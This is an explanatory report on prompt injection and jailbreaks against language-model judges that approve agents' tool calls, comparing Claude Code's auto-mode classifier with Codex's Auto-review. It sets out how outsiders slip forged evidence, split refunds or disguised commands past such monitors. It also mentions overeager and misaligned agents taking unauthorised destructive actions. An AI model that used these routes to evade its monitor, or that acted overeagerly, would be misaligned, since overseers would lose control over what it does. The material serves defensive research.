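# Prompt injection and jailbreaks against language models that approve or block other models' actions

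## What does a judge of another model's actions do, and who would attack it?

A language model takes in text and produces text. An *agent* is a language model that pursues a task by calling *tools*, such as a shell, an email client or a payment interface. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format, known as a *tool call*, and the software around the model carries it out. A tool call contains the name of the tool and the *parameters*, which are the values the tool needs (a command, an address, a sum of money, a line of free text). Many papers call the parameters "arguments".

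*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop. The agent starts with standing instructions from its developer and a request from a user. It may look up background documents and reason in writing about what to do next. Then it generates a tool call, the software executes it, and the result is added as text to everything the model has read so far. The loop then repeats with the added text.

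A *judge* is a separate model that checks each action an agent proposes before the software runs it. The judge reads the proposed tool call, usually with some of the conversation that led up to it, and returns a *verdict* of allow or deny. The software runs the call if the verdict is allow; otherwise, the agent halts or replans.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, call this component a guardrail and explain why operators came to use a language model for it. Hand-written rules are fast and predictable, but they cannot tell whether an action is safe in its context. Classifiers trained on a fixed list of harms recognise those harms but miss new kinds. A general language model can read the whole exchange and judge whether an action makes sense for the task. Commercial coding agents (Claude Code with its auto mode, Codex with its Auto-review) already use one in place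 of human approval.

### The refund desk

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-support agent. The agent can read customers' messages, order records and product pages. It can also call a refund tool that takes an order number, an amount, and a free-text note for the accounts department. A customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked. The agent looks up the order, sees that she paid 40 euros, and proposes a call to the refund tool with her order number, the amount 40, and a note saying that the kettle arrived broken. The judge compares the call with the shop's refund policy, which is in its instructions, and allows it. The tool then issues the refund.

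Now suppose the agent proposes 400 euros for the same kettle. The call is still well formed, since the amount field takes any number. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines a call as syntactically valid if it fits the tool's format, and semantically authorised if the operation and the information in it are permitted for this task, purpose and destination. The judge's only job is to catch calls that are syntactically valid but not semantically authorised.

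The shop could check the amount without a judge, because a few lines of ordinary code can compare it with the order record. The note is harder to check because it can contain any sentence. Dong and colleagues list flexible fields such as notes and metadata among the things that widen a tool's attack surface.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) divides an agent's tools into those that read, which let hostile text in, and those with side effects, which are the attacker's target. At the shop's refund desk, the customer's message comes in through the reading tools, and an attacker would target the tool that issues refunds.

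### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

*Prompt injection* is text placed in data that a model reads, written so that the model treats it as an instruction or as trusted evidence. Nobody has yet removed the weakness behind it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains this weakness by comparing language models with databases. A database engine can keep commands and data apart because it processes them differently. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far. Developers can mark which part is data, which makes attacks harder, but nothing inside the model enforces the boundary.

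His example is a judge of sorts, a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in his CV for the model to approve it. The system is judging a stranger's document, so its decision is based partly on what the stranger wrote.

Prompt injections are usually classified by how they reach the model. In a *direct* injection, the attacker types to the model himself, as when a customer enters hostile text in the shop's chat window to attack the agent. In an *indirect* injection, he plants the text in a web page, an email or a record that the model fetches later, such as the delivery instructions of an order the agent looks up. Practically every injection against the judge is indirect, because the customer never writes to the judge himself. His words reach it only if the software passes his message along or the agent copies them into a parameter.

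A *jailbreak* is input that makes a model break the rules it was trained or told to follow. Writers disagree on how jailbreaking relates to prompt injection. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, by OWASP, the non-profit that ranks software security risks, classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, objects to the same classification in a report by NIST, the US standards institute. Blue41's *Prompt injection 101* treats jailbreaking as a goal and prompt injection as a method that can achieve it.

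Blue41's version fits judges best. The shop has told its judge to deny any refund above the price paid. If text in a customer's message gets the judge to allow one anyway, the text is a prompt injection because of how it reached the judge, and also a jailbreak because it made the judge break its rule. Both are possible because the judge, like the agent, takes its instructions and the untrusted material in one input. The judge therefore adds a check on the agent but has the same kind of weakness.

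Some injections work without making the judge break any rule. Suppose the customer's message contains a forged receipt for 400 euros, and the judge accepts it as genuine. The judge then correctly applies the shop's policy to a false fact. Training the judge to obey the policy would not prevent this, which is why the definition of prompt injection above includes evidence as well as instructions.

### Two ways to be wrong

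A verdict can go wrong in two directions.

| | The judge allows | The judge denies |
|---|---|---|
| **The action is legitimate** (40 euros for the cracked kettle) | Correct | **False denial**: the customer does not get money the shop owes her |
| **The action is harmful** (400 euros for the same kettle) | **False allow**: the shop pays out money it does not owe | Correct |

An action is "harmful" here if it departs from what the people in charge authorised. To count the judge's errors, researchers need to determine whether an action is harmful without relying on the judge. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* uses a fixed check that compares each executed call with what the user's request authorises, independently of the defence under test.

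Papers use "false positive" for opposite errors. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* treats blocking as the positive result. Its false-positive rate is the share of benign actions that the judge blocks, so a false positive is a false denial and a false negative is a false allow. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) treats approval as the positive result. Its judges mark answers to questions (mostly mathematics) as correct or incorrect, and a false positive is a wrong answer that the judge accepts. For a judge of tool calls, that corresponds to a false allow. Similarly, "yes" means "block" for Anthropic's fast filter and "accept" for the judges in *AdvJudge-Zero*.

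The denominators also differ. A false-allow rate normally counts all harmful actions, while an attack success rate often counts only the cases that the judge got right before the attack, as in *AdvJudge-Zero* and *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a judge blocks 90 of 100 harmful refunds when nobody is attacking it, and an attack then gets 9 of those 90 through. The attack success rate is 10%, but the false-allow rate under attack is 19%, because the judge still allows the 10 refunds it missed before the attack. Both figures are accurate for the same judge, so comparing one paper's 10% with another paper's 19% would mislead a reader.

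### The attacker

The attacker is an outsider who writes text that the agent reads. It helps to write the judge as a function,

$$v = J(I, H, a),$$

where *I* stands for the judge's instructions, *H* for whatever part of the agent's history the judge gets to see, *a* for the proposed tool call, and *v* for the verdict. The attacker can put text into *H*, and through the agent he can influence *a*. He cannot touch *I*, and he cannot change the weights, the learned numbers inside the model that make *J* behave as it does.

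This division of powers is close to standard. *ToolFence* (2026) assumes an attacker who can influence the agent's choice of tools and arguments but cannot modify the model, the user's authenticated request or the software that controls execution. *Causality Laundering* (2026) assumes the attacker controls the content that the agent observes, but not the system prompt or the enforcement layer. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, the attacker controls part of the material being judged, but not the questions that the developer asks about it or the thresholds that turn the answers into a decision.

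*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* takes the user's request as the only trusted statement of intent. This common assumption makes sense for a programmer who runs a coding agent on his own machine, but not for the refund desk, where the person typing is a stranger who may want money that is not his. The trusted statement there has to be the shop's policy. If the judge takes the customer's wishes as authorisation, a dishonest customer can get a refund approved just by asking for it.

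Attackers also differ in what they know. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, distinguishes white-box attacks, made with full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, made with minimal knowledge or none, and puts a range of grey-box cases between them. Applied to a judge, the distinction comes down mostly to what the attacker can observe:

- He may see only the verdict. The customer asks, and the refund arrives or it does not. Each attempt teaches him very little, and each one leaves a trace at the shop.
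- He may also see scores, such as the probability the judge gave to "deny". Then a failed attempt still tells him whether he came close, and he can keep the changes that brought him closer.
- He may own a copy of the judge, because the shop uses a model that anyone can download. He can then test as many texts as he likes on his own machine, and the shop sees none of it until he sends the one that worked.

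For an attacker, buying access to a judge can be nearly as useful as having a copy of it. *Same Attack, Different Judge* examines Jev, a commercial judge from TypeSafe AI that charges $0.042 per million input tokens. If a refund case runs to a thousand tokens, a thousand trial verdicts cost about four cents. The study also treats an attacker who knows the judge's questions as the realistic default, since the vendor publishes a recommended set. Keeping the judge's instructions secret is therefore a weak defense.

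The agent can leak more than the operator intends. A denial goes back to the agent as text, and *Causality Laundering* points out that an agent under an attacker's influence can draw inferences from the denial and pass them on. For example, a support agent that tells a customer why his refund failed gives him feedback for his next attempt.

An attacker's persistence matters as much as their knowledge. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* ranks attackers from naive ones, through those who fake authority and those who disguise their text, to those who make an *adaptive attack*, meaning that they revise the attack in response to how the defence reacts. The highest rank is an agent that the attacker completely controls, which obeys every time and tries every variant it has. It is prudent to design a judge for that last case. The judge exists because the agent may fail, so it makes little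 sense to rely on the agent to filter out the worst text first.

A captured agent differs from an agent that pursues its own aims. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, someone has injected a prompt, or it is misaligned and follows a goal that nobody gave it. The remedy in all four cases is to block the action, but the opponent differs. A misaligned agent would choose every word that the judge reads from it and might know a good deal about how such judges behave. An outsider with a customer account has to get his words past the agent first. This report covers attacks by the outsider, not by the misaligned agent.

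### What he might want

The attacker's most obvious goal is to get a harmful action allowed, as in the example of the 400 euros. *Same Attack, Different Judge* adds a harder version of this goal, in which the judge must also be confident in its wrong verdict. This helps the attacker because some operators send a verdict to a human reviewer when the judge reports low confidence.

An attacker might instead want legitimate actions denied. A rival of the shop, for example, gains if its honest customers cannot get refunds. He could write a review of a kettle that the agent reads whenever someone complains about that kettle, and word it to make the judge suspicious of every refund that follows. If people review the doubtful cases, he can also try to fill their queue with harmless ones, so that they have less attention for the rest.

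An attacker might also try to slow the judge down rather than change its verdict. Zhou and colleagues stress that the agent cannot safely proceed until the judge has finished. If the judge writes out its reasoning before it decides, text that makes the reasoning very long delays the refund, and may also delay other agents that share the judge.

In NIST's terms, the theft of the 400 euros violates integrity, while denial and delay are attacks on availability. NIST defined these terms for older predictive systems, but they fit well enough here. Researchers have paid far more attention to integrity. Of the 37 papers on prompt injection attacks that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 30 studied attacks on integrity and 2 studied attacks on availability. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* puts denial of service out of scope, and *Same Attack, Different Judge* touches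 on availability but does not pursue it.

It is less clear how many people are trying these attacks on real systems. OWASP's August 2026 list ranks prompt injection as the top risk for language-model applications for the third year in a row, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) notes that few incidents have been recorded.

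## How are deployed judges built, and how often are they wrong without an attack?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published error rates for a judge that checks the actions of their coding agent. A coding agent reads and edits files in a programmer's project and runs shell commands. Anthropic calls the judge in Claude Code's auto mode a "classifier", and OpenAI calls the one in Codex's Auto-review a "reviewer". Both systems use fixed rules to decide most actions, which saves the time and cost of a model call, and send only the rest to the judge.

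### One command in Claude Code

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a bug and clean up old branches. (A branch is a separate line of work in a code project, stored on the programmer's machine, on a server shared with colleagues, or on both.) The agent first searches the project for the bug. A search cannot change anything, so it is on a fixed allowlist and runs immediately, without a judge. The agent then edits a source file. Anthropic explains that this edit also runs without a judge because the file is inside the project and the programmer can review the change later through version control.

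Next the agent lists the branches on the shared server and proposes a command that deletes several of them. The command goes to the classifier, which works in two stages. The first stage produces a single token, "yes" to block the command or "no" to let it run. It does no reasoning and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it answers "yes", a second stage reads the same input with a different final instruction, to reason carefully before giving a verdict. This keeps the second stage's compute low, since the software has already processed nearly all of the input.

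The second stage should uphold the block here. Anthropic, which adapted the example from its own incident log, gives three reasons: the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the programmer may have meant only the branches on his own machine. After the block, the agent looks for a safer way to finish the task.

A fixed template sets out how the classifier should reach such a verdict. The classifier has to judge what a command would actually do, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the script's contents count. It first checks the action against more than twenty default rules for blocking actions such as mass deletion or sending internal data outside. Then it checks a short list of exceptions, and finally what the user asked for. Users can edit the rules, the exceptions and the description of trusted servers and services.

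### Anthropic's error rates

Auto mode blocks an action only if both stages vote to block it. Its error rates therefore combine like this:

$$\text{false denials} = d_1 d_2, \qquad \text{false allows} = m_1 + (1 - m_1)\,m_2$$

Here *d*₁ is the share of legitimate actions that the first stage flags, and *d*₂ is the share of those flagged actions that the second stage also blocks. Similarly, *m*₁ is the share of harmful actions that the first stage misses, and *m*₂ is the share of flagged harmful actions that the second stage releases. Adding a second stage can only reduce false denials and can only increase false allows. Anthropic measured both effects.

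| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False denials, 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| False allows, 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| False allows, 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The real calls came from Anthropic's employees. The overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee refused something the agent proposed or someone flagged it afterwards. Anthropic generated the 1,000 exfiltration attempts (attempts to send private data out) for the test and disguised many of them.

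The second stage reviewed roughly 850 legitimate calls and released about 810 of them. It also released about 4% of the exfiltration attempts and about 11% of the overeager actions that reached it. This is a good trade-off for a programmer, because the first stage alone would interrupt them on one call in twelve. But a shop whose staff can review one refund in twelve may well prefer the first stage alone, which misses about a third as many exfiltration attempts as the two stages together.

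In most of the missed overeager actions that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, when a user says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code), the classifier takes this as permission to overwrite the shared history. This may also explain why a stage that reasons misses more of these actions than one that does not, since reasoning can produce a justification for the action. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

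The 17% figure is based on only 52 cases. It corresponds to 9 misses, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. That interval assumes the 52 actions are a fair sample, but somebody had to notice each one for it to enter the collection, so the subtlest ones are probably missing. The synthetic set is large enough to give a narrower interval, about 4% to 7%, but only for attempts like the ones Anthropic generated. The first stage's 6.6% does not match any whole number of misses out of 52 (3 would make 5.8%, and 4 would make 7.7%). It might be an average over several runs, but Anthropic does not explain it.

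### Changes since those measurements

The table describes a classifier that ran on Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a research preview for customers on the Team plan. By late November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it was the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, and the classifier ran on Sonnet 5 unless the user chose otherwise. Anthropic's servers can now also do the review as part of the agent's own model requests. If the review produces no verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

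Some of the changes address the problem of consent. The user's approval now has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" no longer clears a block on overwriting a branch unless the user also names the branch. Anthropic has also split its blocking rules into two grades. A specific request from the user can override a "soft" rule, but nothing the user writes in the conversation can override a "hard" one, and the built-in hard rule covers exfiltration. These changes should reduce the misses that Anthropic described, but the old table can't be used to estimate by how much, because the model changed too.

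Some harmful actions pass because they never reach the classifier. If the user has written a narrow rule that allows one shell command, Claude Code normally applies that rule before it consults the classifier. Anthropic warns that such a rule can let through a destructive option that the user did not foresee. A setting sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier instead, but adds delay. Any measured false-allow rate for the classifier excludes the actions that bypass it.

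### The same command in Codex

Codex works inside a *sandbox*, a set of limits that the operating system enforces on what a program can touch. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can by default read files, edit them inside the project folder and run commands there, but it cannot use the network. It could therefore find and fix the programmer's bug without any review. Deleting branches on a shared server needs the network, so Codex has to ask for permission to leave the sandbox. This request went to the programmer by default in the documentation of May 2026, but it goes to the reviewer when Auto-review is on. OpenAI's *Auto-review* stresses that switching it on only changes who answers and gives the agent no new permissions.

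The same thing happens when Codex tries to edit a file outside the project or open a new website in its browser. The reviewer is a Codex agent with a narrower job. It can look things up before it decides, though it rarely does. In April 2026 it ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking with reasoning set to low, according to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Unlike Claude Code, it has no quick first stage, so every request gets this reasoning.

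The reviewer assesses how risky the action is and how clearly the user authorised it. Its policy denies all critical-risk actions. High-risk actions can go ahead only if they have enough authorisation and no rule forbids them, while low- and medium-risk actions can go ahead when the policy allows them. For the branches, the verdict would depend on whether "clean up old branches" authorises deletion from a server that other people use. Claude Code's classifier has to make the same judgement about consent. If the reviewer takes too long or returns no verdict the software can read, the command does not run.

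Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the process with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent continued more safely, and after the other three, it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720. OpenAI warns that the proportions depend on the environment and how the operator configures the sandbox.

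*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's internal configuration, which includes a network policy that allows expected destinations and blocks others outright, and command rules that let common harmless commands run outside the sandbox without approval. A company with looser or tighter rules would send its reviewer a different mix of requests, and would probably see different error rates from the same model.

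### OpenAI's error rates

To measure how often the reviewer denies acceptable requests, Trębacz and colleagues tested it on requests that OpenAI's own users had approved in March 2026. The reviewer approved 99.1% of them. The other 0.9% are false denials only if the users were right to approve them, and users sometimes approve things they should not. The approval rate also doesn't measure how well the reviewer blocks harmful actions, since a judge that allowed everything would score 100%.

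*Recall* is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer correctly denied, and the false-allow rate is the remainder. The reported recall on synthetic overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations, was 90.3%, so the reviewer allowed 9.7% of them. Recall was 96.1% on MonitoringBench, a benchmark of harder cases. There a sequence of actions counted as caught if the reviewer would have denied any action in it, which is easier than denying a particular one.

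The headline recall for synthetic prompt injections is 99.3%, but it covers only three categories: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data to an outside address. Recall over all categories, including destructive deletions and data tampering, was 90.2%, according to a footnote. This raises the false-allow rate from 0.7% to 9.8%. OpenAI says the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because they were not serious enough to block, and that its researchers often agreed.

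The explanation may be right, since some synthetic "attacks" do little damage and a reviewer that blocked them all would be a nuisance. But OpenAI does not report how many of the missed cases its researchers excused, and it is risky to decide that a test case was trivial after the judge has failed it. The 99.3% figure is usable for readers who worry mainly about stolen passwords, but 90.2% is a better starting point for those who worry about deleted files. OpenAI gives no sample sizes for any of these tests, so readers cannot compute confidence intervals.

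Codex has also changed since then. Vaughan's *Purpose-Built Agent Models* (2026) reports that on 16 April 2026 OpenAI replaced the model name "gpt-5.4" in the reviewer's code with "codex-auto-review", a name specific to this job. Vaughan's *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) describes a later command-line option that sends pending approvals through Auto-review while keeping the agent in its sandbox. The November 2026 entries in Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* list maintenance work on the reviewer, such as reusing its history between reviews, but no redesign. The architecture seems stable, but the published rates describe the reviewer of spring 2026.

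### Would a person do better?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the company's classifier with human approvers. Anthropic commissioned and paid for the test, hiring 1,053 professional testers through an unnamed research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

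The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%, so they would have added very little as a second check behind the classifier. They caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked. Perhaps the missed commands looked less alarming to people too.

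Tiredness probably explains part of the result. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. Anthropic reports that real users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code but reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them. This suggests they read some of what they are asked to approve, but plans come up rarely, while permission prompts can come up hundreds of times a day.

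The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and a programmer might look harder at a command that could wipe their own work. The test also measured only false allows, so a person who refused everything would have scored 100%, and the study does not report how many harmless commands either side blocked. Still, more careful testers would have to do several times better to close the gap.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, perhaps based on the work they were doing, and a model graded the harm.

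Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. The comparison is with hurried human reviewers, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, so for many users the realistic alternative to auto mode is no review at all. OpenAI likewise found that a sizable minority of its internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do.

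### Why the two companies' figures do not rank their judges

Anthropic's 0.4% of false denials can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 0.9%, because either product can look better depending on which actions are counted. OpenAI's figure covers only requests to leave the sandbox. Over all the actions in OpenAI's illustration, the reviewer denied 7 in 10,000, or 0.07%. Anthropic's figure covers "tool calls", and the company does not state whether these include the searches and edits that never reach the classifier.

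False allow rates are also hard to compare. Anthropic's 17% comes from 52 real actions and OpenAI's 9.7% from synthetic ones, and the interval around the 17% includes 9.7%. Each company also decided for itself which actions count as harmful. OpenAI's footnote about cases that were "not serious enough" shows how much that decision can change the result. Neither company has published verdicts from running the other's judge on its own test set.

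Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products on the same scenarios. Trajectory Labs tried 72 indirect prompt injections ten times each, using the versions available in July 2026. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and Auto-review. Without the sandbox and the reviewer, the rate for the same OpenAI model was 19.03%. With auto mode off, the rate for the Claude models averaged only 0.09%, so their judge had almost nothing left to stop. The test therefore compares whole products, and its result mostly reflects differences between the agents rather than the judges.

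Zero successes in 720 attempts is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because ten attempts at the same scenario are not independent tests. If each scenario counts once, zero in 72 is still compatible with a true success rate of about 4%. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection instead of the companies' products, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the figures. Willison asks for more independent confirmation. He describes a case that he thinks auto mode could not stop, in which a project's instructions tell the agent to run a malicious helper program that looks routine.

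### Ordinary errors and errors under attack

An error rate measured on a set of cases predicts future errors only if future cases resemble that set, and an attacker can make sure they don't. Of Anthropic's 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts, 57 got past both stages. If an agent makes such attempts at random, each has a 5.7% chance of getting through. An attacker who worked out what those 57 had in common would send only attempts of that kind, and nearly all of them might succeed, even though the judge's error rate on the original 1,000 would still be 5.7%.

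An attacker also changes how often the judge faces a harmful action. Suppose one ordinary action in 1,000 is harmful and the judge misses 17% of those. Then 17 actions in 100,000 do damage. If an attacker controls what the agent proposes, most of the proposals may be harmful, and the actions the judge misses would do far more damage even if its miss rate stayed the same. Anthropic tuned its classifier to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because its internal tests had supplied examples of those, but an overeager agent does not design its commands to get past the judge, as an attacker might.

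Trębacz and colleagues report that human and automated testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, though they do not say how often. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into real coding sessions for two weeks. Anthropic's classifier at first missed 12% of the attacks. Anthropic then strengthened it, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, and the rate fell to 7%, measured partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic warns that the 7% "should not be taken as the miss rate on real traffic". It is also not an upper limit on what an attacker can achieve, because the improved classifier was tested on a prepared set of attacks, and a real attacker could study the new version and devise new attacks.

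## How can text in a tool call's parameters reach and mislead the judge?

At the refund desk, the attacker cannot write to the judge directly, but the agent can pass on his words in a tool call. Suppose a customer who paid 40 euros for a kettle writes that it arrived cracked, that the shop owes him 400 euros, and that a manager has already approved the sum. The agent reads this message with one of its tools and then proposes a call to the refund tool. It enters the order number and the amount, and to explain the amount it copies the claim about the manager into the note for the accounts department. The software sends the whole call to the judge, including the note.

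The remark was plainly the customer's claim in the original message, but the note is part of a call that the shop's own agent wrote. Unless the agent added "the customer says", the judge cannot tell from the note who first made the claim.

A complaint about a cracked kettle was likely to lead to a refund call anyway, so the customer did not have to divert the agent from its task. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) calls this "task tampering" and presents a benchmark of 90 cases from office work, software projects and online marketplaces. In one case, an agent settles a dispute over a damaged item. The user asks it to base the refund on the marketplace's order record, which authorises $899.99, but the buyer's evidence claims $1,074.99. The harm lies in a structured value, such as an amount, in 52 cases and in free text, such as an email or a note, in the other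 38. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time across five models.

Dong and colleagues examined the same step as a privacy problem. They gave five models invented customer profiles and asked for a tool call that did not need the personal details. In most sessions, an untrusted memo claimed that the details were required. The models copied at least one forbidden detail into the parameters in 60 of 120 sessions, and in 8 of the 30 sessions with the strictest privacy policy. The published totals do not separate sessions with a forceful memo from those with a mild one or none, so we cannot tell how much of the copying the memo caused. The totals do show that agents often put details in the parameters that a clear policy told them to leave out.

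### Why the judge has to read the parameters

The judge needs to see a tool call's parameters to decide whether to approve it, so they can't be hidden from it, though that would be the simplest protection. A refund of 40 euros and a refund of 400 euros use the same tool and differ only in a parameter. For a shell tool, the parameter is the command itself.

A judge that saw everything except the free text would still miss problems in the shop's note. People in accounts act on the note, and an agent could paste another customer's address into it. Anthropic removes one piece of text that has no such effects, the description that the agent attaches to a tool call. The classifier still sees the executable payload, including any text that an outsider got into it.

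*ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) compares five settings that show a judge different amounts of context, all of which include the proposed call. The paper describes the two smallest settings as having a "vanishing" surface for prompt injection because they leave out everything that happened earlier in the session. This is right about text that would arrive through the session history, but it overlooks text that the agent has copied into the proposed call.

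### Instructions, forged evidence and disguised actions

The most direct attack is to write an *instruction* telling the judge to allow the refund. But an instruction to a reviewer looks odd in a note about a kettle, and software that scans for injections checks for this kind of wording.

*Forged evidence* gives the judge false information without asking it to do anything. Examples are the remark about the manager's approval and a line made to look like the verdict of an earlier check. Such text can mislead even a judge that follows its rules perfectly.

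Zhang and colleagues measured how much this difference matters for attacks on agents. They kept the harmful outcome of each case fixed and varied only the justification. Some attacks just stated the outcome the attacker wanted. Others gave a false rule for calculating refunds, a false warning about what a smaller refund would trigger, or a false statement of the authorised total. A defence that detects and removes injections cut the success rate of attacks that stated an outcome to 2.4%. Attacks that misstated the current facts still succeeded 12.1% of the time, and attacks that misexplained a value the agent had seen succeeded 9.5% of the time. These rates are for agents, not judges, but a judge that reads the same claim in a note has the same difficulty because the claim looks like ordinary information about the case.

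When a Codex user overrides a denial, the software inserts an approval marker with the developer's authority, according to OpenAI. The marker covers that exact action and one retry, and the reviewing model can still refuse. A customer cannot create the marker but can write a sentence claiming that somebody approved the action. Both reach the reviewer as text, so the protection depends on the model giving them different weight. Anthropic's classifier already reads too much consent into genuine remarks from users, which Anthropic calls "approval-shaped evidence", and an outsider can deliberately write text that resembles such remarks.

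A *disguised action* is a call whose effect is hard to see from its wording. Anthropic addresses such cases with its rule that a script's contents count, and its template also has the classifier treat chained commands as one action. In a simpler case at the refund desk, ten refunds of 40 euros for the same kettle cost the shop as much as one refund of 400, but each looks correct to a judge that sees only one call at a time.

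Showing the judge earlier calls would expose the ten refunds, but some attacks are disguised across a whole session. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) collected 479 attacks on two commercial agents and paired each with the harmless run it was based on. The injected text passed through files, the agent's memory and work handed to other agents before it led to a consequential action, while the agent kept working on its original task. Even a reviewer who knows that a session contains an attack can struggle to determine which pending action first gave a judge enough evidence to stop it.

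### When the judge is not manipulated at all

The customer can also succeed without any hostile text reaching the judge. Suppose he attaches a forged receipt for 400 euros and the agent accepts it. The agent then proposes a 400-euro refund with the note "kettle arrived broken". If the judge sees only the shop's policy and this call, it should allow the refund, because the note is accurate as far as anyone knows, the shop refunds broken kettles, and the judge has no record of the price to compare with the amount.

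This is why Zhang and colleagues found that checking each call against a policy for the task helped little. Attacks succeeded 15.4% of the time with this defence and 17.0% without any defence. The tampered calls mostly used the tools that the policy expected, and the harmful values came from documents the agent read during the task. A judge can consider more than such a policy does, but it needs a trustworthy source for the correct amount.

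Delegation can also make an action look authorised. When a coding agent hands part of its work to a second agent, called a *subagent*, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message. A judge watching only the subagent would treat everything in that instruction as the user's wish. Anthropic therefore runs its classifier when the first agent delegates the task, while the software can still distinguish the agent's choice from the user's request. The classifier also reviews the subagent's actions before the results go back, in case something the subagent read has compromised it, but at that point the classifier can only attach a warning.

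Zhang and colleagues define an injection as content meant to influence a decision that its source has no right to settle, so not every false statement is one. A customer's false claim about the price qualifies, because the shop's order record settles the price. But the shop asks the customer what condition the kettle arrived in, so Zhang and colleagues class a false report of a crack as misinformation. Detecting misinformation usually takes independent evidence, and a judge will not find the false report by reading the note more carefully.

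### How much different judges read

Anthropic shows its classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot argue the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user approved something earlier. It removes tool outputs because hostile text enters the session mainly through them. Suppose a file contains an instruction to post a project's passwords to an outside address, and the agent tries to obey it. The classifier can block the call without seeing the file, because nothing the user asked for would justify posting the passwords.

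OpenAI's reviewer reads more. According to OpenAI, it typically gets the user's messages, the updates the agent showed the user, and the relevant tool calls with their outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. Because it can also make read-only checks, such a reviewer could open the order record at the refund desk and find that the kettle cost 40 euros. But the record might also contain delivery instructions the customer wrote, and the tool outputs may include his whole message word for word.

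Google's Chrome browser uses a judge called the User Alignment Critic. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes it as a separate model, built with Gemini, that vetoes actions that do not serve the user's stated goal. It sees only "metadata" about the proposed action and no unfiltered web content, so a web page cannot poison it "directly". However, the agent that proposes the action has read the page. Parker does not list what the metadata contains, but if it includes text the agent wants to type into a form, the page can still reach the Critic indirectly through that text. Google Cloud makes the stronger claim that the Critic vetoes the action if an injection tries to hijack the agent. Parker's more modest account is easier to defend, but it gives no measured rate of the Critic's success or failure.

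An operator can also choose how much the judge reads. Dreadnode's *AgentJudge*, a judge for security-testing agents, has five settings:

| Setting | What the judge reads besides its rules and the proposed call |
|---|---|
| Rules only | Nothing |
| Intent only | The system prompt and the user's messages |
| Intent and calls (the default) | The same, plus earlier tool calls without their outputs |
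| Intent, calls and summaries | The same, plus a one-sentence summary of each output |
| Full | The entire session, with the agent's reasoning and the raw outputs |

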